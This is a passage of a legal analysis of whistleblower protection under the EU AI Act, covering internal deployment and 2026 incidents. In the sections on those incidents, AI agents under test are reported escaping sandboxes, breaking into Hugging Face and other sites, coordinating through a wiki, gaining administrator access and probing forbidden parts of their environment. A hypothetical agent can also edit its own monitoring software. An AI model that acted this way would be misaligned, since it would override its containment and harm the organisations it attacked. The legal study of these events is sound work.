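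National bodies are better placed than the AI Office to advise an employee on whether to report at all. The AI Office wants the information, and it does not apply the national law that the employee's protection depends on. The German reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice, for example, advises people on protection against reprisals before they report. AIWI recommends that insiders speak to a lawyer before they contact the AI Office, and it can put them in touch with lawyers who work for free.

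## Do the duties cover a model used only inside the company?

The duties probably cover a model that the company plans to release, even while only its own staff can use it. The AI Act is unclear about models the company never plans to release. Koivula and Koch expected this to stay uncertain after August 2026, and they warn that it is unclear whether people who report risks arising solely from internal deployment would be protected.

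### Why internal use matters

OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before its public release in 2023. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter for a legal commentary, cites this case and several newer ones. For example, Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still training the model. Pistillo also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. The GPT-4 figure is how long one company used one model before release, while METR's is an average lead in capability, so the two figures don't show that the gap has shrunk.

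An internal model may also have more freedom than the public version, such as permission to change the company's code or use its computing power. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models that had helped make training those models more efficient. Pistillo mentions the worry that AI systems will design their own successors faster than people can check the results. Outside researchers cannot test a model they have no access to, so a warning about it will usually have to come from an employee.

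California's 2025 AI law expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but the AI Act has no such provision.

### Why the duties might not apply

Under Article 2(1), as reproduced by AGORA, the Act applies to a company that places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". For a general-purpose model, the article includes only placing on the market. The legislature evidently considered companies that build AI for their own use, but it included own use only in the rules for systems.

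The definition of a provider supports the same conclusion. A company that develops a model becomes its provider only by placing it on the market, and Articles 53 and 55 impose duties on providers. On this reading, a company that never supplies its model to anyone else has none of those duties.

Four other provisions help the company:

- Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models so as to leave out those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
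- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that someone specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model or system before it reaches the market or enters service. Testing in real-world conditions does not benefit from this exclusion.
- Recital 97, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes". The processes must not be essential for providing a product or service to others, and the use must not affect people's rights.

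The recital is the most direct of these, but it also weakens the company's main argument. An exemption for some internal uses would be unnecessary if internal use could never count as placing a model on the market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list internal use as an example of placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that ranks job applicants for the Paris office could therefore be covered even if no customer uses it, while one that only summarises the engineering team's meetings probably would not be. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

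### Pistillo's main argument for coverage

To do useful work inside a company, a model usually has to be part of an AI system, with software that gives it instructions and lets it run code or search files. Pistillo reasons as follows:

1. The company builds its model into an internal system, such as a coding agent.
2. It gives the system to staff in the EU for their work. This is a supply for its own use in the Union, so the company has put the system into service.
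3. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. The duties on general-purpose models therefore apply.

He expects this to cover most internal use at frontier companies, because a model without such software can do little. He adds that it would be strange if the Act applied to internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not to those built on the most capable ones.

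The company's best answer is the next sentence of the same recital, which exempts purely internal processes. It could argue that this is an exception to the general rule in the sentence on systems, and that it covers internal tools. The employee can reply that, according to the sentence after that, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The word "always" suggests that the exemption is only for less capable models.

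The company would point out that the exemption applies "in any case", and that an obligation is only "relevant" if it applies. The order of the sentences slightly favours the employee, because the sentence on systemic risk comes after the exemption. The drafters also gave a reason for that sentence, which is the serious harm these models could cause.

However, both sides rely on a recital. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), which Pistillo cites, the Court of Justice held that a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. A judge who thinks "placing on the market" plainly means supplying somebody else could therefore reject Pistillo's third step.

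His second step also depends on where people use the system. If only staff in San Francisco have access, the company has not put it into service in the EU. Pistillo notes that Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies if the output of their system is used in the EU, as when engineers in Dublin use results from an agent in California. But that provision mentions only systems, so it is doubtful that it extends the duties on models to these companies.

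### The argument from a broad reading of "market"

Pistillo's other argument is that a company could be said to place its model on the market when it gives the model to its own engineers for work, whether or not the model is part of an AI system. The argument combines three sources. Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. A 2023 EU regulation on products linked to deforestation uses a similar phrase that covers goods for use in a trader's own business.

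He finds this reading less persuasive and doubts that it fits the natural meaning of the words. It would also leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", although the Act uses both terms. Their definitions differ too, as the first refers to use "on the Union market" and the second to use "in the Union".

Pistillo cites the Commission's example of internal processes to support his argument, but leaves out its condition that the processes must be essential for a service or affect people's rights. With that condition, the example supports only part of his argument. He concludes that whether the Act applies to internal deployment "remains an open question".

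### How much do the research exclusions cover?

Article 2(6) exempts a model only if the company developed it specifically for scientific research and put it into service solely for that purpose. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the resulting model or system is in service. A general-purpose model that staff use for experiments, contracts and customer emails has more than one purpose.

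The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes them by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. He suggests that the AI equivalent of scientific research could include work on a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. He would class work on using computer chips more efficiently as product-oriented.

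Pistillo has doubts about both tests. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is obviously scientific despite its size, so scale may be a poor guide. Purpose is hard to determine because a general discovery about how models learn may improve the company's next product. An AI company could describe much of its work as science, and a court would have to decide how direct the connection to a product must be.

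The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers work on a model before it enters service, not work the model does afterwards. On Pistillo's reading, it therefore ends when the company deploys the model internally. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers all of the training or only some of it.

Article 3(63) is harder for the employee, because its exclusion for models "used for research" could mean models that researchers study or models that do research for them. She would answer that the exclusion only covers use before a model is placed on the market, and that under Recital 97 this model counted as placed on the market when the company put the internal system into service. If a court rejects that reading of the recital, this answer fails too.

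### A model that the company will release

Pistillo warns against confusing a model used only inside the company with one awaiting public release. In the second case, the company will certainly become a provider, and the only question is when its duties start.

The European Commission considers the lifecycle of a model "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run". This is the main training run, on a large amount of data, that gives the model its general abilities, and smaller experimental runs can come before it. Any later development by the provider, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously throughout that lifecycle, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

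An earlier section used the example of a board that approves a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations on 1 March. Suppose that the run starts on 1 April, takes 100 days at a constant speed, and produces a model that the company releases in November:

| Date | Event | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Board approves the run | The company must notify the Commission by 15 March |
| 1 April | Pre-training starts | The lifecycle begins |
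| 21 April | Training passes 10^25 operations | The presumption of high-impact capabilities applies |
| 10 July | Pre-training ends | Later fine-tuning belongs to the same model |
| 1 August | Staff start using the model | The lifecycle duties continue |
| 1 November | Public release | The company places the model on the market |

If an engineer discovers on 10 August that contractors can copy the model's weights, she does not need to wait until November to report it, because on the Commission's reading the company is already failing to protect the model. Her position would be weaker for a problem from the first three weeks of April, when the lifecycle had begun but the model had not yet reached the threshold for the stricter duties.

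Some of the Act's duties apply before release. Article 52 can require notification before training is complete, and Article 55 names development as a source of the risks that a provider must assess. The company could object that Article 2(8) excludes development before release and that the guidelines are not binding. If a court agreed despite these provisions, the engineer could still report a breach that was "very likely to occur", provided she had evidence that the company would not fix the problem before November.

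For signatories to the Code of Practice, the first recital of the Safety and Security chapter expressly includes development before a model reaches the market. The trigger points for a signatory's quicker checks can include new users getting access, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, and the Code defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. Signatories must also secure a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, unless an openly available model is already more capable.

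The Commission's broad definition of a model can also cover internal versions. Suppose the company releases a version with safeguards in November and keeps a stronger version without them, from the same pre-training run, for its researchers. On the Commission's reading, the two versions are the same model, and it is on the market. An employee can therefore report that the company never assessed the internal version's risks. The same may be true if the company releases only a smaller model distilled from the large one (trained to imitate it). The dispute over models that never leave the company is therefore mainly about models that share no pre-training run with a released one.

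### Is it reasonable to believe that a disputed duty applies?

An employee can have reasonable grounds to believe that the duties apply to an internal model even if lawyers disagree. Her grounds are stronger if she relies on the Commission's guidelines, or on a reading that a published legal commentary supports, than if she relies only on her own impression of what the law ought to cover. She should then remain protected even if the Court of Justice later decides that the duties do not apply to internal models.

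But disagreement among lawyers is not enough by itself. Her employer could point out that Pistillo qualifies most of his conclusions with "could" or "arguably". If she thought there was only a one-in-five chance that the duty applied, a court might find that she did not believe it did. The Directive does protect reasonable suspicions, but it is unsettled whether that includes a suspicion about what the law requires.

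The argument also has to fit her facts. Pistillo's main argument gives little support to an employee whose company restricts the model to one office in San Francisco. An email about a launch date, on the other hand, could turn a disputed case into a fairly easy one. Before she reports, she should check what she already knows about these points:

- whether the company plans to release the model
- whether a released model comes from the same pre-training run
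- who in the EU can use the model
- whether a service for customers depends on it

If the company's lawyers have told staff that the Act does not cover internal models, the Commission's example of essential internal processes gives her good reason to doubt that advice, unless they have explained why the example does not apply to her model.

### An internal model that does AI research

Suppose a company with offices in San Francisco and Dublin trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and decides never to release it or any version of it. The company builds the model into a research agent that proposes experiments, writes training code and selects data for the company's next commercial model. The agent can also edit the software that monitors it, and nobody has assessed whether it could escape human control or tamper with the model it is helping to train. Thirty engineers in Dublin use the agent,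 and in October 2026 one of them wants to report this to the AI Office.

She can first argue that the company has infringed Article 55 for the internal model. The company gave the agent to its Dublin staff, so it put a system into service in the EU, and under Recital 97 the model inside it counts as placed on the market. The company will reply that AI research is a purely internal process. She can point to the word "always" in the recital. She can also argue that the agent is essential for the company's products. That is plausible if the agent runs 70% of the experiments for the next model and the company could not meet its release date without it, but much less so if it saves each engineer an hour a week.

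The exclusion for scientific research should not help the company, because the agent's purpose is to improve a product. The company might argue that it built the agent only for science, even though the agent contains a general-purpose model. Pistillo leaves open whether such a system could fall outside the Act separately from its model. But the research here is product-oriented whether the court looks at the agent or the model.

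Her argument about the internal model is reasonable, but she can make a stronger one about the next model. The company intends to release the next model, so that model's lifecycle began with its own pre-training run. Article 55 requires the company to assess systemic risks from the model's development, and an agent that nobody has assessed is writing part of the training code. Recital 110 mentions the risk of models training other models, and the Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A signatory must also describe in its Model Report how it plans to use other AI models to develop the model further. If the company's risk assessment leaves out the agent, the engineer can report that omission without first showing that the Act covers internal deployment.

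If pre-training of the next model has not started, its lifecycle has not begun, and she would have to show that a breach is very likely. If pre-training is under way, she should put the next model first in her report and the internal one second. Her information about the next model would still concern a possible breach even if the AI Office decided that the internal model was outside the Act. If only the San Francisco staff used the agent, she would have little basis for a report about the internal model, but her report about the next one would be just as strong.

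## Would reports about the AI test incidents of 2026 have been protected?

The Directive would probably have protected an employee who reported these incidents after 2 August 2026, if her report included information the companies had not already published. Before that date, she would have had to rely on another law for protection. Whether the AI Act applies is disputed, because the models were being tested when they broke into other organisations' computers.

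### What the companies disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but AI agents got online and, from 11 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data. It says that an internal research model never intended for release carried out most of the attack, and that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

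For a whistleblower, the dates that matter are those on which people learned something:

- **Late May.** A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which the tests do not allow.
- **5 July.** OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity knocks out an internal service. It tightens access, and the tests later resume.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
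- **20 July.** OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents. It announces this the next day.
- **26 August.** OpenAI publishes detailed findings, including what the team saw in May.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their assignment therefore did not cover what staff knew in May.

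On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the company reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three such incidents, affecting three organisations.

In another case, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for developers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

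### Was the model covered?

An employee who knew about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack would have had the easiest case. If the model was already on sale in the EU in July, OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion for testing before a model reaches the market. The test version's weaker safeguards compared with the public one would not help the company either, because the Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, generally counts the most advanced versions of a model as part of that model, even if they have few or no safeguards.

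The same reasoning applies to any Anthropic model that was on sale at the time. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* names Opus 4.7 and Mythos as the Anthropic models that overstepped limits in tests.

OpenAI's internal research model is a harder case. The company says it produced this model through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and normally starts from a pre-trained model. If OpenAI also used that pre-trained model for a product on sale in the EU, the Commission's guidelines would treat the research model and the product's model as one, and the duties would apply. If not, the employee would have to rely on the disputed arguments about internal deployment from the previous section. OpenAI describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't show that the two share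 a pre-trained model, since separately trained models can be equally large. An engineer on the team would probably know whether they do.

A Commission official has proposed a different criterion. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is in testing, but that the Act applies if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the statement, this broad reading will probably lead to legal disputes with the companies.

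The official's test is sensible as policy but has little support in the Act's text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and a model's escape does not amount to supplying it. The Act's exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent's accidental attack on a live website does happen in the real world, but it hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which is a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose.

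Even if a court later rejects the official's statement, it gives a reporting person good grounds for believing that the Directive covers her report, because it is a public statement by the authority that enforces the Act. The statement would not help with a report she made in August, because it became public only in October.

### Did the companies have to report the incidents?

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents. Article 55 is about models, whereas Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one involving an AI system. The difference causes little difficulty here, because an agent is an AI system.

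The bigger problem is that a cyberattack is not among the harms listed in Article 3(49). Measure 9.3 of the Code, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, does include cyberattacks:

| Harm | In Article 3(49)? | Code's deadline for a first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of secure storage | No | 5 days |
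| Death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |

An employee could argue that the Code's drafters regarded a serious cyberattack as a serious incident in itself. The company would answer that, under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails for any term that Article 3 defines, so a cyberattack counts only if it also causes one of the listed harms. The five-day deadline would still have a purpose, because a company would have to report serious damage to property within 5 days instead of 15 if a cyberattack caused it. The company probably has the better argument about the wording.

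The intrusion may have caused a listed harm anyway. If the private data included personal data about people in the EU, someone may have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The agents also ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and the cost of repairing them might amount to serious harm to property, though this is arguable because the Act does not define property. The intrusion is much less likely to count as a disruption of critical infrastructure, because the damage does not seem to have been irreversible.

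The harm is even less obvious in the DseWiki incident. Thousands of unwanted edits are a nuisance to the site's operator, but hardly serious harm to property. OpenAI still sent the Commission an incident report. This does not prove that the company thought it was obliged to, because under the Code's recitals a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a cautious company might report anything that could qualify.

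If the Code's deadline applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had until 25 July, five days after it made the connection. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Code requires a first report that includes the dates, the harm, the model involved and the chain of events, so a phone call would not be enough. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An employee who knew that the company had only made a call could report that, though she would still need to connect the missing report to Article 55.

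She might also argue that the five days began earlier. By 5 July, OpenAI was dealing with agents that had gained unauthorised access to its own infrastructure, and one team had known about part of the problem since May. Under the Code, the period starts when the company becomes "aware" of its model's involvement, but the Code does not specify whose knowledge counts. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, a company could delay its reports by not telling them about incidents. But OpenAI could reply that nothing it knew of before the attack on Hugging Face was serious enough to report.

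In May the team probably saw a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories do not have to report near misses separately, and mention them only if the near misses form a pattern connected to a serious incident that did happen. An employee who wanted to report in May or June would therefore have done better to rely on the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

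### Was the weak containment itself an infringement?

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b) fits the facts best, because these risks include cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

The escape alone does not prove an infringement, because the Act does not require companies to prevent every accident. At OpenAI, some agents exploited previously unknown flaws, which a company can miss even if it takes reasonable precautions. OpenAI could also argue that it had to lower the safeguards to find out what the models could do, and that Article 55 requires this kind of testing.

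The warning signs are harder for the company to explain. Suppose an engineer on the team had written in June that agents had reached the internet in a test that forbade it, that the tests were continuing, and that nobody had reassessed the risk. Her report would have linked a specific fact to a specific duty. Her case would have been stronger if she had seen the training data that OpenAI analysed after the incident, which showed that agents' attempts to probe forbidden parts of their environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

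OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly, restricted their internet access and put more computing power into monitoring. An employee could cite these measures to show that better protection was possible. But they do not prove that the earlier protection was inadequate, because companies often tighten security even after an accident that was not their fault.

An Anthropic employee could have made a similar argument about the configuration mistake. She would not have needed to show that anyone made it deliberately, since negligent omissions also count. The company would have replied that one wrong setting does not make its whole risk management system inadequate. This defence is reasonable, but it is weaker if nobody had checked whether the test environments were isolated.

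It is less clear that the companies infringed the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d), which mainly concerns protecting the model from outsiders, because here the models attacked other people's systems. But OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The Code includes AI models in its definition of insider threats, so a signatory's security measures should address the risk that a model copies its own weights. If the agents could have reached the weights through that cluster, an employee could reasonably have reported this as a security failure too. If they could not, she should rely on the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

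### Reports before and after 2 August

The companies' duties already applied in May. If the Act covered the models, weak containment in June could have infringed it, even though the Directive did not yet protect reports of such infringements.

An engineer who reported in June could not have relied on Article 87, even if her company dismissed her in the autumn. The Directive's older coverage would not have helped much either. A report about data protection would have been premature because the agents had not yet taken any private data from Hugging Face. By late July they had, and a report that the agents had taken personal data might have qualified.

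National law could still have protected her, depending on where she worked. Irish law already covered breaches of the AI Act, and German law has done so since 29 July, the day before Anthropic's announcement. German law also covers reports of crimes, including breaking into a computer. But that offence requires intent, and there is no sign that anyone at either company intended the attacks.

A report made after 2 August about what happened in May or July falls under Article 87. An employer might object that this applies the Directive retroactively. The objection is weak, because the Directive limits how the company may treat an employee who reports in August or later, without changing what the company had to do in July.

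Some of the omissions may also have continued. If on 10 August a company had still not told the AI Office about a sufficiently serious incident, it was breaching its reporting duty that day. An employee who reported this would not have to rely on events before the start date.

After 2 August, the more common difficulty would have been that much of the story was already public. Suppose that the engineer who saw the warning signs in May works in an EU country whose whistleblower law covers the AI Act only from 2 August. Her position depends on when she reports to an authority:

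| Date of her report | What she reports | Is she protected? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 June | The agents reached the internet and the tests are continuing | Not under Article 87. This is firm. |
| 10 August | The same facts, which OpenAI has not yet published | Probably. The timing is no obstacle, but the company can dispute whether the research model was covered. |
| 10 September | The same facts, copied from OpenAI's published findings | Probably not, because she adds nothing new. |
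| 10 September | A manager read the team's warning in May and decided to continue | Probably, for the same reasons as on 10 August. |

If she reported in June and again in August, while the facts were still unpublished, her employer could claim that it dismissed her because of the June report.

### Does it matter if the harm was in Australia?

Some of the agents' targets were outside the EU. Punto Informatico mentions Australian and American websites as well as European ones. Suppose an agent under test read patients' records on the portal of a public health insurance scheme such as Australia's Medicare, and nobody in Europe was affected.

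The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) does not require the harm to happen in the EU. If the intrusion delayed an Australian patient's treatment and seriously harmed her health, it would fit the definition. The Code also asks for reports of serious incidents without limiting them to Europe. The case is more difficult if the agent only read the records, because the definition refers to EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and Australian privacy law is not one of them. EU data protection law might apply if the company handled the data through an establishment in Europe, but that would be difficult to show for an agent that nobody had told to collect the data.

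An employee who reports the Australian intrusion only as a harm to Australians may fall outside the Directive, especially if the model was not on sale in the EU. The Commission official's test would not cover this case, because it depends on an impact on the EU market. Systemic risks must also have an effect at EU level.

She should instead describe the intrusion as evidence of how the company handles risk. If the company sells the same model in Europe and has not fixed the weakness, the next target could be a hospital in Lyon. Her report would be about a failure to mitigate a risk to the EU, and the events in Australia would show that the risk was real. This argument is fairly strong if the model is on the European market. If the model never leaves the company, the argument is only as strong as the arguments about internal deployment.

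### How the EU found out

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from "a corporate blog post". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The officials who said that the companies had told them beforehand contradict his claim about the blog post, at least as far as the Commission is concerned. Both accounts may be partly true, since the Commission could have known for a day or two without telling members of the Parliament.

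On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already in use. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data, which were unrelated to the incidents.

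In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. So far, the Commission seems only to have asked them questions. On 6 November, the AI Office sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. Three days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, told Portuguese journalists that the first steps are always requests for information and that the Commission can also open investigations.

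Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. She also said that they must always report an incident, but Article 3(49) covers only serious ones. An employee who relied on that remark when reporting a smaller incident would have some support for her belief that the company had to report it, but a court would follow the text of the Act.

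The requests for information make some reports easier. Suppose an engineer knows of a fourth intrusion at a company that has told the AI Office about three. If the company left it out of its reply to a formal request under Article 91, she can report the incomplete reply as an infringement. She does not have to show that the intrusion was a serious incident, or that the model involved was already on the market, as long as the request was lawful and covered such cases. The company could still challenge the request by arguing that the Act does not cover tests, but the omission is simple to prove because she can compare the reply with what she knows happened.

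## Which frontier safety concerns break no AI Act duty?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff warn others about the risks of their technology. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) says that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that concerned the signatories were not yet regulated. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI, TIME reported, and six signed anonymously.

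The AI Act, dated nine days later, now regulates many of these risks. But the Directive protects only reports about breaches of law, so the complaint still holds for any danger the Act does not regulate.

### What has the AI Act changed since the letter?

The letter's examples of risk were deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and the loss of control of autonomous AI. Loss of control and harmful manipulation are now two of the four risks that every signatory to the Code of Practice must examine. The Code gives less attention to inequality. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, a company must consider related risks, such as discrimination and concentration of power, when it lists possible risks, but it may conclude that its model poses none of them.

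Hilton and colleagues also complained that companies had only weak obligations to share safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society. The first complaint is out of date because providers now have to document their evaluations, report serious incidents and answer the AI Office's requests, but they still have almost no obligation to share safety information with civil society.

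They asked companies for four promises:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no use of staff's vested shares to punish it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- a culture in which staff can raise concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

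EU law now provides part of each of these. It bans waivers of whistleblowers' rights, the AI Office accepts anonymous reports, and the Directive protects some public disclosures. But the letter called for them to cover any "risk-related" concern, and the Directive covers only breaches. The Directive also probably does not protect staff in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

The AI Act's broad definition of systemic risk helps in some unusual cases. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the American legal think tank LawAI, gives the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. California's AI bill, as it stood when LawAI wrote, would probably not have protected a report about this, because it covered only four ways a model could cause harm. The AI Act has no such closed list, and public security is one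 of the interests it protects. An employee could therefore argue that a company had to assess this risk, as long as the risk was specific to the most capable models and could have a significant impact on the EU market.

### Testing the concerns

An employee can ask the same four questions about any concern:

1. Does the Act cover the model?
2. Does it impose a duty that fits the concern?
3. Has the company broken that duty, or is it very likely to?
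4. If not, has the company set up an artificial arrangement to escape a duty, so that the words "object or purpose" in the Directive help?

The table applies if she works in an EU country whose whistleblower law covers the AI Act and she reports to an authority. "Arguable" means she has a reasonable case but her employer could contest it.

| Concern | Model covered? | Duty? | Broken or very likely to be? | "Object or purpose"? | Result |
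| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody assessed whether a model on sale could escape human control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Covered |
| Model never offered in the EU | No | No | No | Only against a sham | Outside |
| Model below the compute threshold but as capable as the best | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the company treats it as an ordinary model | Not needed | Arguable |
| Model below the systemic-risk class in compute and capability | Yes | No safety duty | No | Only if the company split the training to stay below | Outside |
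| System that only armed forces use | No | No | No | No | Outside |
| Commercial model that armed forces also use, never assessed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Covered |
| Risk judged acceptable after a proper process | Yes | Yes | No | No | Outside |
| Development that staff think is too fast | Yes | No | No | No | Outside |
| Understaffed safety team | Yes | Indirectly | If the assessment suffered | No | Arguable |
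| Public promise openly dropped | Yes | No | No | No | Outside |
| Public promise secretly broken | Yes | Perhaps, also under consumer law | Depends on the promise | No | Arguable |
| Near miss | Yes | To mitigate the risk | If the company ignored it | No | Arguable |
| Welfare of AI systems | Yes | No | No | No | Outside |

A model that never leaves the company would also be arguable, for the reasons in the section on internal deployment.

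### Models that stay out of the EU or below the threshold

Suppose a company sells a model in the United States and India but blocks European customers. An engineer in its Dublin office learns that nobody tested whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Such a pathogen could easily reach Europe, but the Act's duties on models apply only to those placed on the EU market, so the company has not infringed Article 55.

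She should still check whether the company sells another version from the same pre-training run in Europe, because the Commission would then treat the two as one model. She should also check whether another firm has built the model into a product and sold it in the EU. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that firm counts as the model's provider if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. The engineer could then report the firm's missing assessment, provided she deals with the firm through her work.

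The "object or purpose" part of the Directive's definition of a breach does not cover a company that stays out of the EU market, because the Act leaves it free to do so. It might cover a company that sold the model to its own Swiss affiliate, which then resold it to customers in France under another name.

A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations may still fall under the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, because the compute figure only creates a presumption. The legal condition is that the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Suppose a more efficient training method lets a company equal the best models on sale with only 6 × 10^24 operations. An engineer could argue that the model meets the condition, so the company had to notify the Commission within two weeks and comply with Article 55.

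The company would reply that a few good test scores do not prove that its model matches the most advanced ones, and that the Commission can designate the model if it disagrees. The engineer's argument is reasonable if the model does well across many tests, and stronger if the company advertises it as the best in the world. It fails if the model is mediocre overall but dangerous in one field. She could tell the AI Office about such a model, and the Commission might designate it, but at the time of her report the company would not be in breach of a safety duty.

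Raising the threshold could also limit what whistleblowers can report. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and suggested raising the threshold as one option. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would lose the presumption. That may be sensible if the model is no longer near the frontier. But unless the model was still classified as having systemic risk for another reason, its developer's staff could no longer report a missing risk assessment as a breach of Article 55.

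### Military and national-security use

Article 2(3) of the Act, in AGORA's copy, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone supplies or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Suppose an army chooses targets with a program that finds people in drone footage, and a rescue service uses the same program to find flood victims. The Act can apply to the rescue service's use but not to the army's. An engineer who fears the army will mistake civilians for soldiers therefore has no infringement of the Act to report, even though the army's use may be the most dangerous one.

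The military exclusion mentions AI systems but not models. If the army's program runs on a general-purpose model that the company also sells to ordinary customers, the company still has to assess that model's systemic risks. If it never did, the engineer can report that. She should describe the missing assessment and leave out what the army does with the program.

The law is less clear if a company trains a general-purpose model only for a defence ministry. The engineer could argue that the exclusion does not mention models. The company could answer that Article 2(3) also says the Act does not affect member states' competences over national security, and that it would be odd to exclude a weapon's software but regulate the model inside it. The company probably has the better argument.

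Koivula and Koch note that the Directive excludes national security matters, particularly reports about defence or security procurement under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They add that EU courts interpret that article strictly. A company therefore cannot exempt an ordinary commercial model from the Directive just by signing a military contract.

### When the company has followed the process

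Suppose a company tests its model thoroughly and estimates a 1% chance that the model will help cause an attack that kills 10,000 people. It concludes that the benefits justify this risk and releases the model. An employee who finds this appalling has no breach to report, because the Act requires the company to assess and mitigate the risk but sets no maximum acceptable risk.

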